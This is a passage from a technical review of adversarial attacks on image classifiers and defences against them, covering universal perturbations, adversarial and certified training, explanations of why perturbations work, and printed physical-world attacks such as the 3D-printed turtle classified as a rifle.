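The inequality holds because every $v_j$ lies within the budget. Standard adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the universal risk, whereas this method minimises a lower bound. The loss on the $k$ known patterns can therefore become very small while the model remains vulnerable to another pattern.

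A linear model can easily become immune to a fixed set of perturbations while remaining vulnerable to new ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and a score with weights $w$ is unaffected by ten given perturbations if $w\cdot v_j=0$ for each of them. Those ten conditions leave 3,062 dimensions in which to choose weights that still classify well. The attacker then computes the worst perturbation for the new weights, which is again $\varepsilon$ times their signs.

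Sun and colleagues tested the method on six networks, adding one of ten precomputed perturbations to each training picture with 50% probability. They also told the defender which label the attacker would aim for. The share of attacked pictures that received this label fell from about 77% to 22.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The defence is useful for the computation it requires, but far more attacks succeeded against it than against the better methods in the same comparison.

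### A growing set, treated as a game

Pérolat and colleagues train the classifier against a growing set of perturbations. They treat training as a game in which one player chooses a classifier to lower the loss and the other, the "conman", chooses one perturbation for the whole training set to raise it. If each player responds only to the other's latest move, the classifier can lose its resistance to an older perturbation as it adapts to the newest one, and the conman can then use the older one again.

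Fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past moves. Write $\mathcal{L}(f,v)$ for the average loss of classifier $f$ on the training set with $v$ added, and let $v_0=0$ stand for the clean pictures. In round $n$ the players choose

$$v_n=\arg\max_{v\in\Delta}\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathcal{L}(f_i,v),\qquad f_n=\arg\min_f\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathcal{L}(f,v_i).$$

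The algorithm's output is a random draw from all the classifiers, which would require keeping them all in memory. Pérolat and colleagues instead train a single network on the average of the objectives from all rounds so far, and compute each new perturbation against that network.

This shortcut gives early perturbations more weight than late ones, because they appear in more of the averaged objectives. With two perturbations in the set, the clean pictures have a weight of 71%, the first perturbation 21% and the second 8%. The weighting probably helps clean accuracy, but it also makes the network slow to adapt to the conman's latest perturbation.

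The tests used budgets of 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and 24 on ImageNet, on a scale of 0 to 255. In each round, the group measured accuracy under the newest perturbation before training on it, so the attacker always had access to the current defended network. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training but higher than with standard adversarial training, and accuracy under attack was the highest of the three. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack nearly equalled clean accuracy. The method also improved resistance to universal patches on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

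Standard adversarial training gave no robustness in Pérolat and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mummadi and colleagues, who trained with a budget of only 2 and measured resistance to perturbations of up to 28. Pérolat and colleagues attribute their result to the size of their perturbations, which is larger than usual in this kind of training, but that size was 16, well below 28. The two groups also used different networks and different searches. Pérolat and colleagues list 20,000 steps per perturbation, a hundred times as many as Mummadi and colleagues used in each round, and may have found perturbations that the shorter search missed.

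### A generator retrained after each defence

A generator network can produce new perturbations on demand, whereas any list of them is finite. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a network that turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation, scales it to the budget and adds it to a picture. Training pushes the score of the model's original label below that of some other label. Different random numbers give different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, these caused error rates between 67% and 85% on three ordinary networks.

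Metzen's paper prompted them to attack adversarial training. They knew it as an anonymous submission to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and cite it for the claim that adversarial training effectively eliminates universal perturbations on CIFAR-10. To test this, they trained a generator against a VGG-19 network, retrained the network on the generator's output, trained a new generator against the retrained network, and continued for 20 rounds.

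After each retraining, the network classified nearly all of the previous generator's pictures correctly, yet the next generator fooled it again. The attack's success fell by 25% between the first round and the last, and then neither the network nor the generator improved. Hayes and Danezis don't make clear whether the 25% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If the first generator did as well as in their main test of VGG-19, where it caused a 67% error rate, the last one still caused an error rate between 42% and 50%.

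This is good evidence that a model can overfit even to a large family of universal perturbations if they are computed before retraining starts. It is much weaker evidence against Metzen's claim, because his adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. The retraining also seems to have used only the latest generator each time, so it could have fallen into the cycles that fictitious play tries to avoid.

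### One perturbation updated alongside the weights

Shafahi and colleagues minimise the universal risk itself. Their universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation $\delta$ throughout and improves it a little with every batch, so the work spent on it accumulates. For each batch, the algorithm

1. adds the current $\delta$ to all pictures and updates the weights to lower their loss,
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ under the new weights, averaged over the batch,
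3. moves every entry of $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of that gradient's sign and clips the result to the budget,
4. carries $\delta$ over to the next batch.

This takes two gradient computations per batch, twice as many as ordinary training and about a quarter as many as adversarial training with seven PGD steps. A faster version computes both gradients in the same pass and updates the weights and $\delta$ simultaneously, which takes almost no more computation than ordinary training.

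| Data and budget (0 to 255 scale) | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under universal attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Alternating updates | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Simultaneous updates | 93.5 | 86.1 |
| ImageNet, 10 | Ordinary | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, 10 | Alternating updates | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 | Simultaneous updates | 48.4 | 28.3 |

The ImageNet rows are for AlexNet, an early and fairly small network. With the much deeper ResNet-101, the method raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%. On CIFAR-10, the simultaneous version matched the accuracy of standard adversarial training under attack, was about six percentage points more accurate on clean images, and used a small fraction of the computation.

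The perturbation $\delta$ could lag behind the weights. The network would then train against a perturbation that suited an earlier version of itself, and its training loss would be misleadingly low. The algorithm's large step reduces this risk, since an entry of $\delta$ can move from $+8$ to $-8$ within two batches. When Shafahi and colleagues replaced the sign step with a plain gradient step, updating $\delta$ made no visible difference to the model's accuracy, and the resulting models were relatively vulnerable.

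This explanation also fits the weaker results of the simultaneous version, because that version updates $\delta$ using weights that the same step replaces. Measuring the lag would require pausing training at intervals and comparing $\delta$ with a universal perturbation optimised from scratch for the same weights.

For the final test, the group computed new universal perturbations with full access to each trained model. They used their own gradient attack and, on some models, the older DeepFool-based one. The reported accuracies may be somewhat too high, because the strength of such attacks depends heavily on their starting point and step size. The training also protects only partly against perturbations made for single images. Under PGD with a budget of 8, the CIFAR-10 network trained against universal perturbations kept 17.2% accuracy, compared with 45.8% after standard adversarial training.

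### Democratic Training

Sun and colleagues start from a finished model, which a developer may have obtained from somebody else, and repair it without computing any universal perturbation. Their method, Democratic Training, relies on a pattern that they observed in the network's hidden layers. They convert the activations of the neurons in a layer into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1 and compute the entropy

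$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is high when many neurons contribute about equally and low when a few dominate.

Pictures with and without a universal perturbation had similar entropies in the early layers, but in the deep layers the entropy was clearly lower for perturbed pictures. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it was 7.1 on clean pictures and 5.62 on perturbed ones. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to an even spread over about 1,200 and 280 neurons, respectively. Sun and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contributes a few strong features that drown out those of the picture.

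The repair uses at most 5% of the training data. For each clean picture, the algorithm searches within the budget for a perturbation that lowers the entropy of a deep layer. It then updates the weights on a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures, all with their correct labels. This is adversarial training with a different attack objective, and the perturbations are again specific to each picture. The repair took 7 to 36 minutes per network on one graphics card and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

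The next table shows how often a targeted universal perturbation of size 10/255 produced the attacker's label. The attacker computed the "old" perturbations on the original network and the "new" ones by running the same attack again on the repaired network.

| Network and data | Before repair (%) | After repair, old perturbations (%) | After repair, new perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
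| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1 | 7.7 | 28.8 |
| GoogleNet, ImageNet | 58.4 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7 | 0.4 | 17.4 |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 objects | 84.2 | 1.8 | 40.9 |
| ResNet50, satellite pictures | 78.4 | 4.8 | 36.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 3.1 | not reported |

The headline fall in average attack success rate, from 79.4% to 2.8%, is for an attacker who doesn't know the model has been repaired. Against an attacker who does, the average success rate on six networks was 23.6%, and accuracy under attack was 48.6%. Sun and colleagues call this success rate very low, which seems overstated because it is near 40% on two of the networks. The comparison with adversarial training also appears to use old perturbations, so the 2.2% success rate against TRADES may be too favourable as well.

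Results for other attacks were similar. Perturbations computed before the repair with four other methods, including a generator and a patch that covers 2% of the picture, succeeded less than 3% of the time on average against the repaired models. When the attacker recomputed them for the repaired ImageNet ResNet50, the gradient attack by Mummadi and colleagues succeeded 16.5% of the time and the generator 1.1%. The defence is weaker against untargeted attacks, which changed the label of 30% of pictures after the repair, and 56% for VGG19.

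Sun and colleagues also designed an attack that avoids the low-entropy signal by rewarding perturbations that keep the entropy high. On the original ResNet50, such a perturbation reached an entropy of 7.07, almost exactly the value for clean images, and still succeeded on 75.9% of images. Low entropy is therefore common with universal perturbations but not necessary for them to succeed.

After the repair, these entropy-aware perturbations succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases, but the attacker seems to have computed them on the original network. With no weight on entropy, the attack is the ordinary one, and it succeeded in only 0.1% of cases in this test, compared with 11.5% when it targeted the repaired network. The obvious next test is an entropy-aware attack on the repaired network.

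### Certified training

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, gave the first certification method for universal perturbations. For each picture $i$ and wrong label $j$, they compute a linear function of the perturbation that never exceeds the margin by which the correct label wins:

$$m_{ij}(\delta)\;\ge\;a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}.$$

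A picture is safe under $\delta$ if this lower bound is positive for every wrong label. An optimisation program then looks for the single $\delta$ within the budget that leaves the fewest pictures safe, and at least that many pictures in the batch are guaranteed to be safe under any $\delta$ within the budget.

The gain comes from using the same $\delta$ for all inputs. The earlier classifier, which predicts the sign of an input of $+1$ or $-1$, has margins $1+\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With a budget of 1.5, each margin can fall to $-0.5$ when checked separately, so the certified accuracy is 0. But the first margin stops being positive only when $\delta\le-1$, and the second only when $\delta\ge1$. No single $\delta$ satisfies both conditions, so the joint check certifies 50%, which is the true worst-case accuracy.

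The guarantee for a batch extends to the whole distribution with a correction for chance. For a batch of $n$ random pictures and a confidence of $1-\xi$, Zeng and colleagues subtract the value $t$ that solves

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac4n\ln\frac1\xi.$$

At 95% confidence, this is about 13 percentage points for 100 pictures and 4 points for 1,000.

Xu and Singh developed the training method CITRUS for such certification. It builds on interval propagation, which replaces a picture with a box of possible pixel values and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the network classifies every picture in the box correctly.

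CITRUS first finds an ordinary adversarial perturbation for every picture in a small batch. It then adds to each picture the perturbations of all the others, draws a small box around each result, and trains the network to lower the worst loss in these boxes. A universal perturbation has to fool many pictures, so the perturbations that matter for each picture are mostly those that fool other pictures. When Xu and Singh also included each picture's own perturbation in a CIFAR-10 run, clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy hardly changed, from 39.88% to 40.06%.

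The boxes don't cover the whole budget, so training alone gives no guarantee. Xu and Singh get the guarantee by running a verifier afterwards on groups of five pictures, with one shared perturbation per group. The perturbation can differ between groups, so the result is a cautious estimate for a truly universal attack. The table compares CITRUS with whichever earlier method had the highest certified accuracy. The earlier methods all train against perturbations made for single pictures.

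| Data and budget | CITRUS: clean / certified (%) | Best earlier method: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 99.27 / 98.41 | 99.19 / 98.65 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 99.04 / 95.61 | 98.75 / 95.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.45 / 66.98 | 79.76 / 66.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12 / 39.88 | 52.38 / 41.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62 / 26.27 | 28.98 / 24.71 |

The benefit is mainly in clean accuracy, and certified accuracy is about the same. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xu and Singh give a certified accuracy of 35.62% in their introduction but 39.88% in their results. The lower number is probably a mistake, since it is identical to the clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

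At the same budget, the verifier could guarantee 0.87% accuracy for universal adversarial training, 1.51% for a later variant that treats each class separately, and 0% for standard adversarial training. The class-wise network had 94.91% accuracy on unperturbed images, so getting the CITRUS guarantee means giving up about 32 points of that accuracy.

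## What the remaining perturbations contain and whether image changes destroy them

None of these defences stops every attack, and an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each picture is the hardest to stop. Such perturbations look like noise to a person, but Metzen found that a detector can spot them, which suggests that they have something in common. Experiments on ordinary networks also suggest this.

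### Learning from mislabelled pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations alter patterns that really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,$$

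and robustly useful if it still predicts the label under the worst perturbation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

Such a feature can predict the class very well. Suppose 1,000 pixel values are on average 0.1 above mid-grey in cat pictures and 0.1 below it in dog pictures, and each value also varies independently by about 1. A single pixel is almost useless for identifying the class. The mean of all 1,000 varies by only about 0.03, so its sign gives the right class for 99.9% of pictures. But an attacker who lowers every value by 0.2, far less than the natural variation of one pixel, moves the cat average from 0.1 to −0.1.

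To find out whether real perturbations exploit features like this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training picture, for example of a dog, and choose a target label, for example "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the picture "cat".
3. Store the perturbed picture, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
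4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they drew the target label at random, and in the other they assigned each class a fixed wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet (%) |
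|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks learned to recognise real cats from pictures of other things with a "cat" perturbation added.

A perturbation also changes robust features slightly, for instance by making a dog's ears more pointed, and the network could have learned from those changes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this accounts for a small part of the accuracy in the random version, but it can't explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule version. If every dog is labelled "cat" in training, a network that learns visible shapes will call clean dogs cats, and its accuracy will be close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied on the perturbations more than on the shapes in many cases.

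The result also supports the idea that singular perturbations can share a recognisable pattern. The attack made each perturbation for one picture, but a network trained on the perturbed pictures learned something that held for new pictures. The same idea explains why attacks often transfer between networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures, the architectures that learned most were also those that the original attacks fooled most often.

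Some perturbations lack this content. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival to the feature account, attributing adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and the features overlap. The patterns also have some meaning to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial picture, and they did better than chance for most of the pictures.

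Ilyas and colleagues also tested how adversarial training affects these features. For every training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new picture then contained the features that this network uses and few others that predict the label. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they made the pictures with an ordinarily trained network instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Adversarial training thus seems to make a network ignore many brittle features, so an attacker has to work with the features that remain.

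### How universal perturbations differ

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* compares universal and image-specific perturbations, both computed by PGD to make the model predict a chosen label. Most of the tests used an ordinary ResNet-18 and ImageNet images in ten broad classes. Each perturbation was limited to a Euclidean length of 6 or a change of 8/255 per pixel value.

The researchers first cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels out of a universal perturbation and tested each square alone. The squares that most often produced the target label were those in which a person could make out the target, such as a bird's head. For perturbations with a limited length, the researchers rescaled all squares to equal strength, so the best squares weren't simply the strongest. Image-specific perturbations had no recognisable regions. At least with the per-pixel budget, the weak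 squares also contribute, because the attack became less successful when the researchers blanked them out or replaced them with copies of the best squares.

The group then shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically across the images. Image-specific perturbations, tested on 256 images, fell to a 10% success rate, which is chance for ten classes, once shifted by more than eight pixels. Universal perturbations stayed above chance.

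The difference arises because a universal perturbation $v$ has to work on a picture and on a shifted copy of it, both of which are plausible inputs. If the model's answer doesn't depend on position, shifting the picture under $v$ has the same effect as shifting $v$ the other way over the original picture, so the shifted $v$ must work too. An image-specific perturbation only has to work on one picture in one position.

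Universal perturbations are easier for people to interpret, but networks learn much less from them. The group repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of perturbation and random target labels.

| Data and budget | Trained on image-specific perturbations (%) | Trained on universal perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes, length 6 | 74.5 | 23.2 |
| ImageNet, ten classes, 8/255 per pixel value | 78.7 | 26.5 |
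| CIFAR-10, length 1 | 64.3 | 23.3 |

These are accuracies on clean images, where guessing would give 10%. The accuracies for universal perturbations are so low that small changes to robust features could account for much of them. When a fixed rule assigned the labels, accuracy was still 19.1%, compared with 26.5% for random labels, so some of the signal must come from non-robust features.

The change from one kind of perturbation to the other begins with very few images. Accuracy was 74.5% when each perturbation had to work on one image, and fell to 57.1% for two images, 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. The need to work on several images changes what the perturbation contains, rather than just splitting its budget between them, since halving the budget for a single image gave 76.6%. Recognisable shapes appeared only from about 64 images, which may be why heaps of 64 improved on standard adversarial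 training in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, while heaps of 8 did not.

The group also tested a network trained against perturbations of length 6. When they amplified a universal perturbation computed on the ordinary network, the ordinary network reacted more strongly, but the adversarially trained one didn't react at any strength. Both networks reacted to a universal perturbation of length 30 computed for the adversarially trained network, and the ordinary network did so even when the perturbation was scaled down. The ordinary network therefore responds to the features that fool the robust one, as well as to many that the robust one ignores. According to the same paper, Mummadi and colleagues found universal perturbations against adversarially trained networks much easier to see than those against ordinary networks.

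### Why attacks on robust networks look like the target class

*On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos) shows a picture of a bird that an attack pushes towards the label "ship" with increasing budgets. The picture still looks like a bird with added noise when the attack targets an ordinary network, but it gradually turns into what a person would call a ship when the network is adversarially trained. The input gradients of the two networks differ in the same way, and because PGD follows the gradient, the perturbation has the same structure.

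Helland and VanHoudnos trace the effect to smoothness. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately linear, and with a per-pixel budget the worst case is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to each pixel. The ordinary term places the decision boundary between the classes, and the penalty flattens the model elsewhere. The penalty discourages the model from relying on a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, while a few large differences between the classes remain worth using. The pair argue that these two terms are enough to make perturbations recognisable, although their evidence is pictures judged by eye.

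Ilyas and colleagues worked out a case in which the turn of the gradient can be calculated. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions around the opposite centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and the best ordinary classifier has the gradient $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Adversarial training with a limit on the length of the perturbation learns the right centres but replaces $\Sigma$ with

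$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows.

For example, suppose the classes differ in shape, with centres at $\pm1$ and a variance of 1, and in texture, with centres at $\pm0.2$ and a variance of 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 20, because texture varies so little within each class. An attack on it changes almost only texture. With $\lambda=10$, the weights become about 0.84 and 1.46, and the attack also changes shape, which accounts for most of the difference between the classes.

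Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation. Natural pictures occupy a small, smooth surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Most random changes lead off this surface, while changes along it produce other plausible pictures. If $P_x$ projects a vector onto the directions along the surface at $x$, the share of the gradient that points off it is

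$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

The model's response to very small random noise $u$ is $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, so the same ratio measures how much of that response comes from the part of the noise that leads off the surface. A model that is relatively insensitive to that part must have gradients that point towards plausible pictures.

Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between directions along the surface and directions off it. But Srinivas and colleagues argue that the model must stay sensitive along the surface to tell the classes apart, so training reduces sensitivity mostly off the surface. In support, they measured several kinds of robust model and found that lower sensitivity off the surface went with gradients closer to those of a generative model. They also found that robustness can be too weak or too strong for the gradients to align well.

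Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, also produces recognisable gradients, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) observed in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have such gradients and obtained significant robustness. However, recognisable gradients don't guarantee high robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in networks that were trained with small perturbation budgets, kept nearly ordinary accuracy and were not very robust.

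Recognisable gradients do not establish that robust networks process images as people do. Helland and VanHoudnos avoid the usual word "interpretability" because they doubt that such gradients explain how the model reaches a decision. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives a stronger reason for caution. A small change can turn a handwritten 3 into what a person reads as a 5, and a network trained to be robust to changes of that size may still classify it as a 3. Making networks more robust to ordinary attacks made them more vulnerable to changes of this kind.

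### Printed attacks and the destruction rate

A perturbation that works inside a computer may fail once a camera has photographed it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the destruction rate to measure this. It counts only pictures that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. For a transformation $T$, such as blur,

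$$d=\frac{\text{number of these pictures with the correct label again after }T}{\text{number of these pictures}}.$$

If an attack fools the model on 60 pictures and blur restores the correct label on 15 of them, the destruction rate is 25%. A low rate may mean that the perturbation survived, or that the transformation damaged the picture so badly that the model would misclassify it even without the perturbation. For example, blurring every picture to a uniform grey would leave almost all errors in place.

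Kurakin and colleagues printed pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone under normal indoor light and fed the cropped photos to an undefended Inception v3 network. The table gives destruction rates for randomly chosen pictures, with perturbation budgets on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Attack | Budget 16 (%) | Budget 8 (%) | Budget 4 (%) | Budget 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 12.5 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 61.1 |
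| Several small steps | 40.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 71.7 |
| Several small steps towards the least likely label | 72.2 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |

Each experiment used only 102 pictures, so small differences mean little. But the single-step attack, the simplest one, clearly survived photography best, probably because attacks with many small steps rely on finer patterns. With this attack and a budget of 16, accuracy was 36.4% on the photos and 36.3% on the original files, as photography undid some errors and caused about as many new ones.

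The group also applied simpler changes to 1,000 pictures attacked with a budget of 16. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks, or fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% of the attacks that took several steps.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance between the camera and the object severely disrupted most attacks. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), says that the early printed attacks seemed to work only in limited settings, with the picture directly in front of the camera.

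### Whether adversarial training makes perturbations more fragile

All these measurements are from undefended networks, whereas Metzen found that blur, brightness and contrast changes undo perturbations more easily after adversarial training. No independent group seems to have repeated that comparison. Since brightness and contrast changes had so little effect in the 2016 tests, his finding implies a marked difference for at least those two, but he doesn't give its size in the abstract.

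The finding is plausible because adversarial training can leave a perturbation barely strong enough to change the label, so that weakening it slightly restores the correct one. Suppose the correct label leads by 10 points on a clean picture. Against an ordinary network, an attack that uses the whole budget might lower the lead by 100 points, to −90. If blur halves the effect of the perturbation, the lead is still −40 and the attack succeeds. Against an adversarially trained network, the same budget might lower the lead by only 12 points, to −2. The same blur then brings the lead back to +4, which makes the label correct again. The perturbation is more fragile here only because its margin was so small, and a somewhat larger budget would widen that margin again.

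A reserve of confidence can't be the whole explanation, however. Kurakin and colleagues ran a second set of photo experiments on pictures that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the single-step attack with a budget of 16, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the attack with several small steps. They suspect that the latter attack often reached high confidence by fitting exact pixel values, and that photography disturbed the fit.

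The mix of remaining perturbations may also contribute to their fragility. Universal perturbations tolerate shifts better than image-specific ones, so if adversarial training mainly removes universal ones, the average remaining perturbation will be more fragile even if no individual perturbation has changed. This argument relies on a test of shifts in an ordinary network, and blur or contrast changes could have different effects.

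There is reason to expect the opposite of Metzen's result for blur, because blur removes fine detail first and perturbations against adversarially trained networks contain larger, recognisable shapes. A good replication would measure the destruction rate on both kinds of network at several budgets, and would compare attacks that lower the correct label's lead to the same value. It would also report how well each network classifies clean pictures after the same changes.

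### Attacks that allow for the changes

Even if a replication confirmed the finding, it would apply only to attacks computed without regard to blur or lighting. Another perturbation within the budget might survive blur even if the one PGD finds does not.

In the example above, the strongest perturbation lowers the lead by 12 points, but only by 6 after blur. Suppose a coarser pattern lowers it by 11 points with or without blur. PGD would still produce the first perturbation, because 12 is more than 11, and the measured destruction rate could be 100%. But an attacker who wanted the perturbation to survive blur would choose the coarser pattern and succeed. If the best blur-resistant pattern lowered the lead by only 9 points, the destruction rate would be the same, but no such attack would exist within the budget and the protection would be real.

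Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a general method called Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution of transformations $t$, for example random rotations and lighting, and a target label $y_t$, and solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log P\big(y_t\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big].$$

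The first term rewards the target label on average over the transformations. The second penalises visible differences $d$ from the original, with weight $\lambda$. At each step, the algorithm draws new random transformations and follows the average gradient through them.

The group attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shift, brightness and noise. The undefended Inception v3 network assigned the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of cases on average. For 200 simulated objects with altered textures, seen from random viewpoints, the average was 83.4%. The group also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The network labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photos and correctly in two, and a baseball as an espresso in 59 photos and correctly in ten.

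Attacks can survive image changes that the attacker didn't plan for. The attacks in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) were designed to withstand random noise, but they also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary attacks.

Testing a network with random perturbations can't rule out such attacks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found successful attacks on 94.2% of the ImageNet pictures they tried on a ResNet50. They then gave each vulnerable picture 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large as the attack, and these caused an error on only 2.5% of the pictures.

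Metzen's finding therefore doesn't imply that adversarially trained systems will face fewer successful physical attacks. They may face fewer from attackers who simply print an ordinary digital attack. For attackers who plan for transformations in advance, the answer depends on how large a perturbation they can use. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and adversarial training also raises the size an attacker needs. Together, these could make a planned attack easy to see. But the turtle and the baseball fooled an undefended network, and the decisive test would be to run the same method against an adversarially trained one, with printed objects and real photographs. An attacker with a sticker or a printed patch may not care about being seen, and adversarially trained networks did poorly against patches even without a camera.

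## The traces adversarial training leaves in a model

Adversarial training changes both the model and the perturbations that can still fool it. Some changes to the model, such as the shapes of its filters, could only help someone work out how the developer trained it. Others suggest that the model has learned to tell perturbed pictures from clean ones without the separate detector network that some developers add. Signs of this appeared when researchers trained on a mix of clean and perturbed pictures, and when they trained against single-step attacks.

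### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed pictures

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which replaces each value $x$ in a channel (the output of one filter) with $\gamma(x-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned weight and bias. After training, a batch may contain only one picture, so the network takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from running averages recorded during training.

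Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that including clean pictures in adversarial training can make a network less robust. They trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet using PGD with 30 steps and a perturbation budget of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, then attacked them with 2,000 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong label. Robust accuracy was 20.9% for a network trained on equal numbers of clean and perturbed pictures, and 39.2% for one trained only on perturbed pictures.

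To explain this, they proposed the two-domain hypothesis, which holds that clean and adversarial pictures come from different distributions. If so, a mean and standard deviation computed over the mixture suit neither group. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean pictures and 4 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. An equal mixture has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so after normalisation the two groups have means of about −0.9 and +0.9, each with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Normalising each group separately gives both a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes the difference.

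Xie and Yuille tested the hypothesis by giving one network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for perturbed images, while sharing all the filters. Using the adversarial set, the network had a robust accuracy of 38.3%, almost as high as when trained without clean images. Using the clean set, it reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary network. In 20 randomly chosen channels, the recorded means and variances also differed clearly between the two sets, and tended to be larger for perturbed images.

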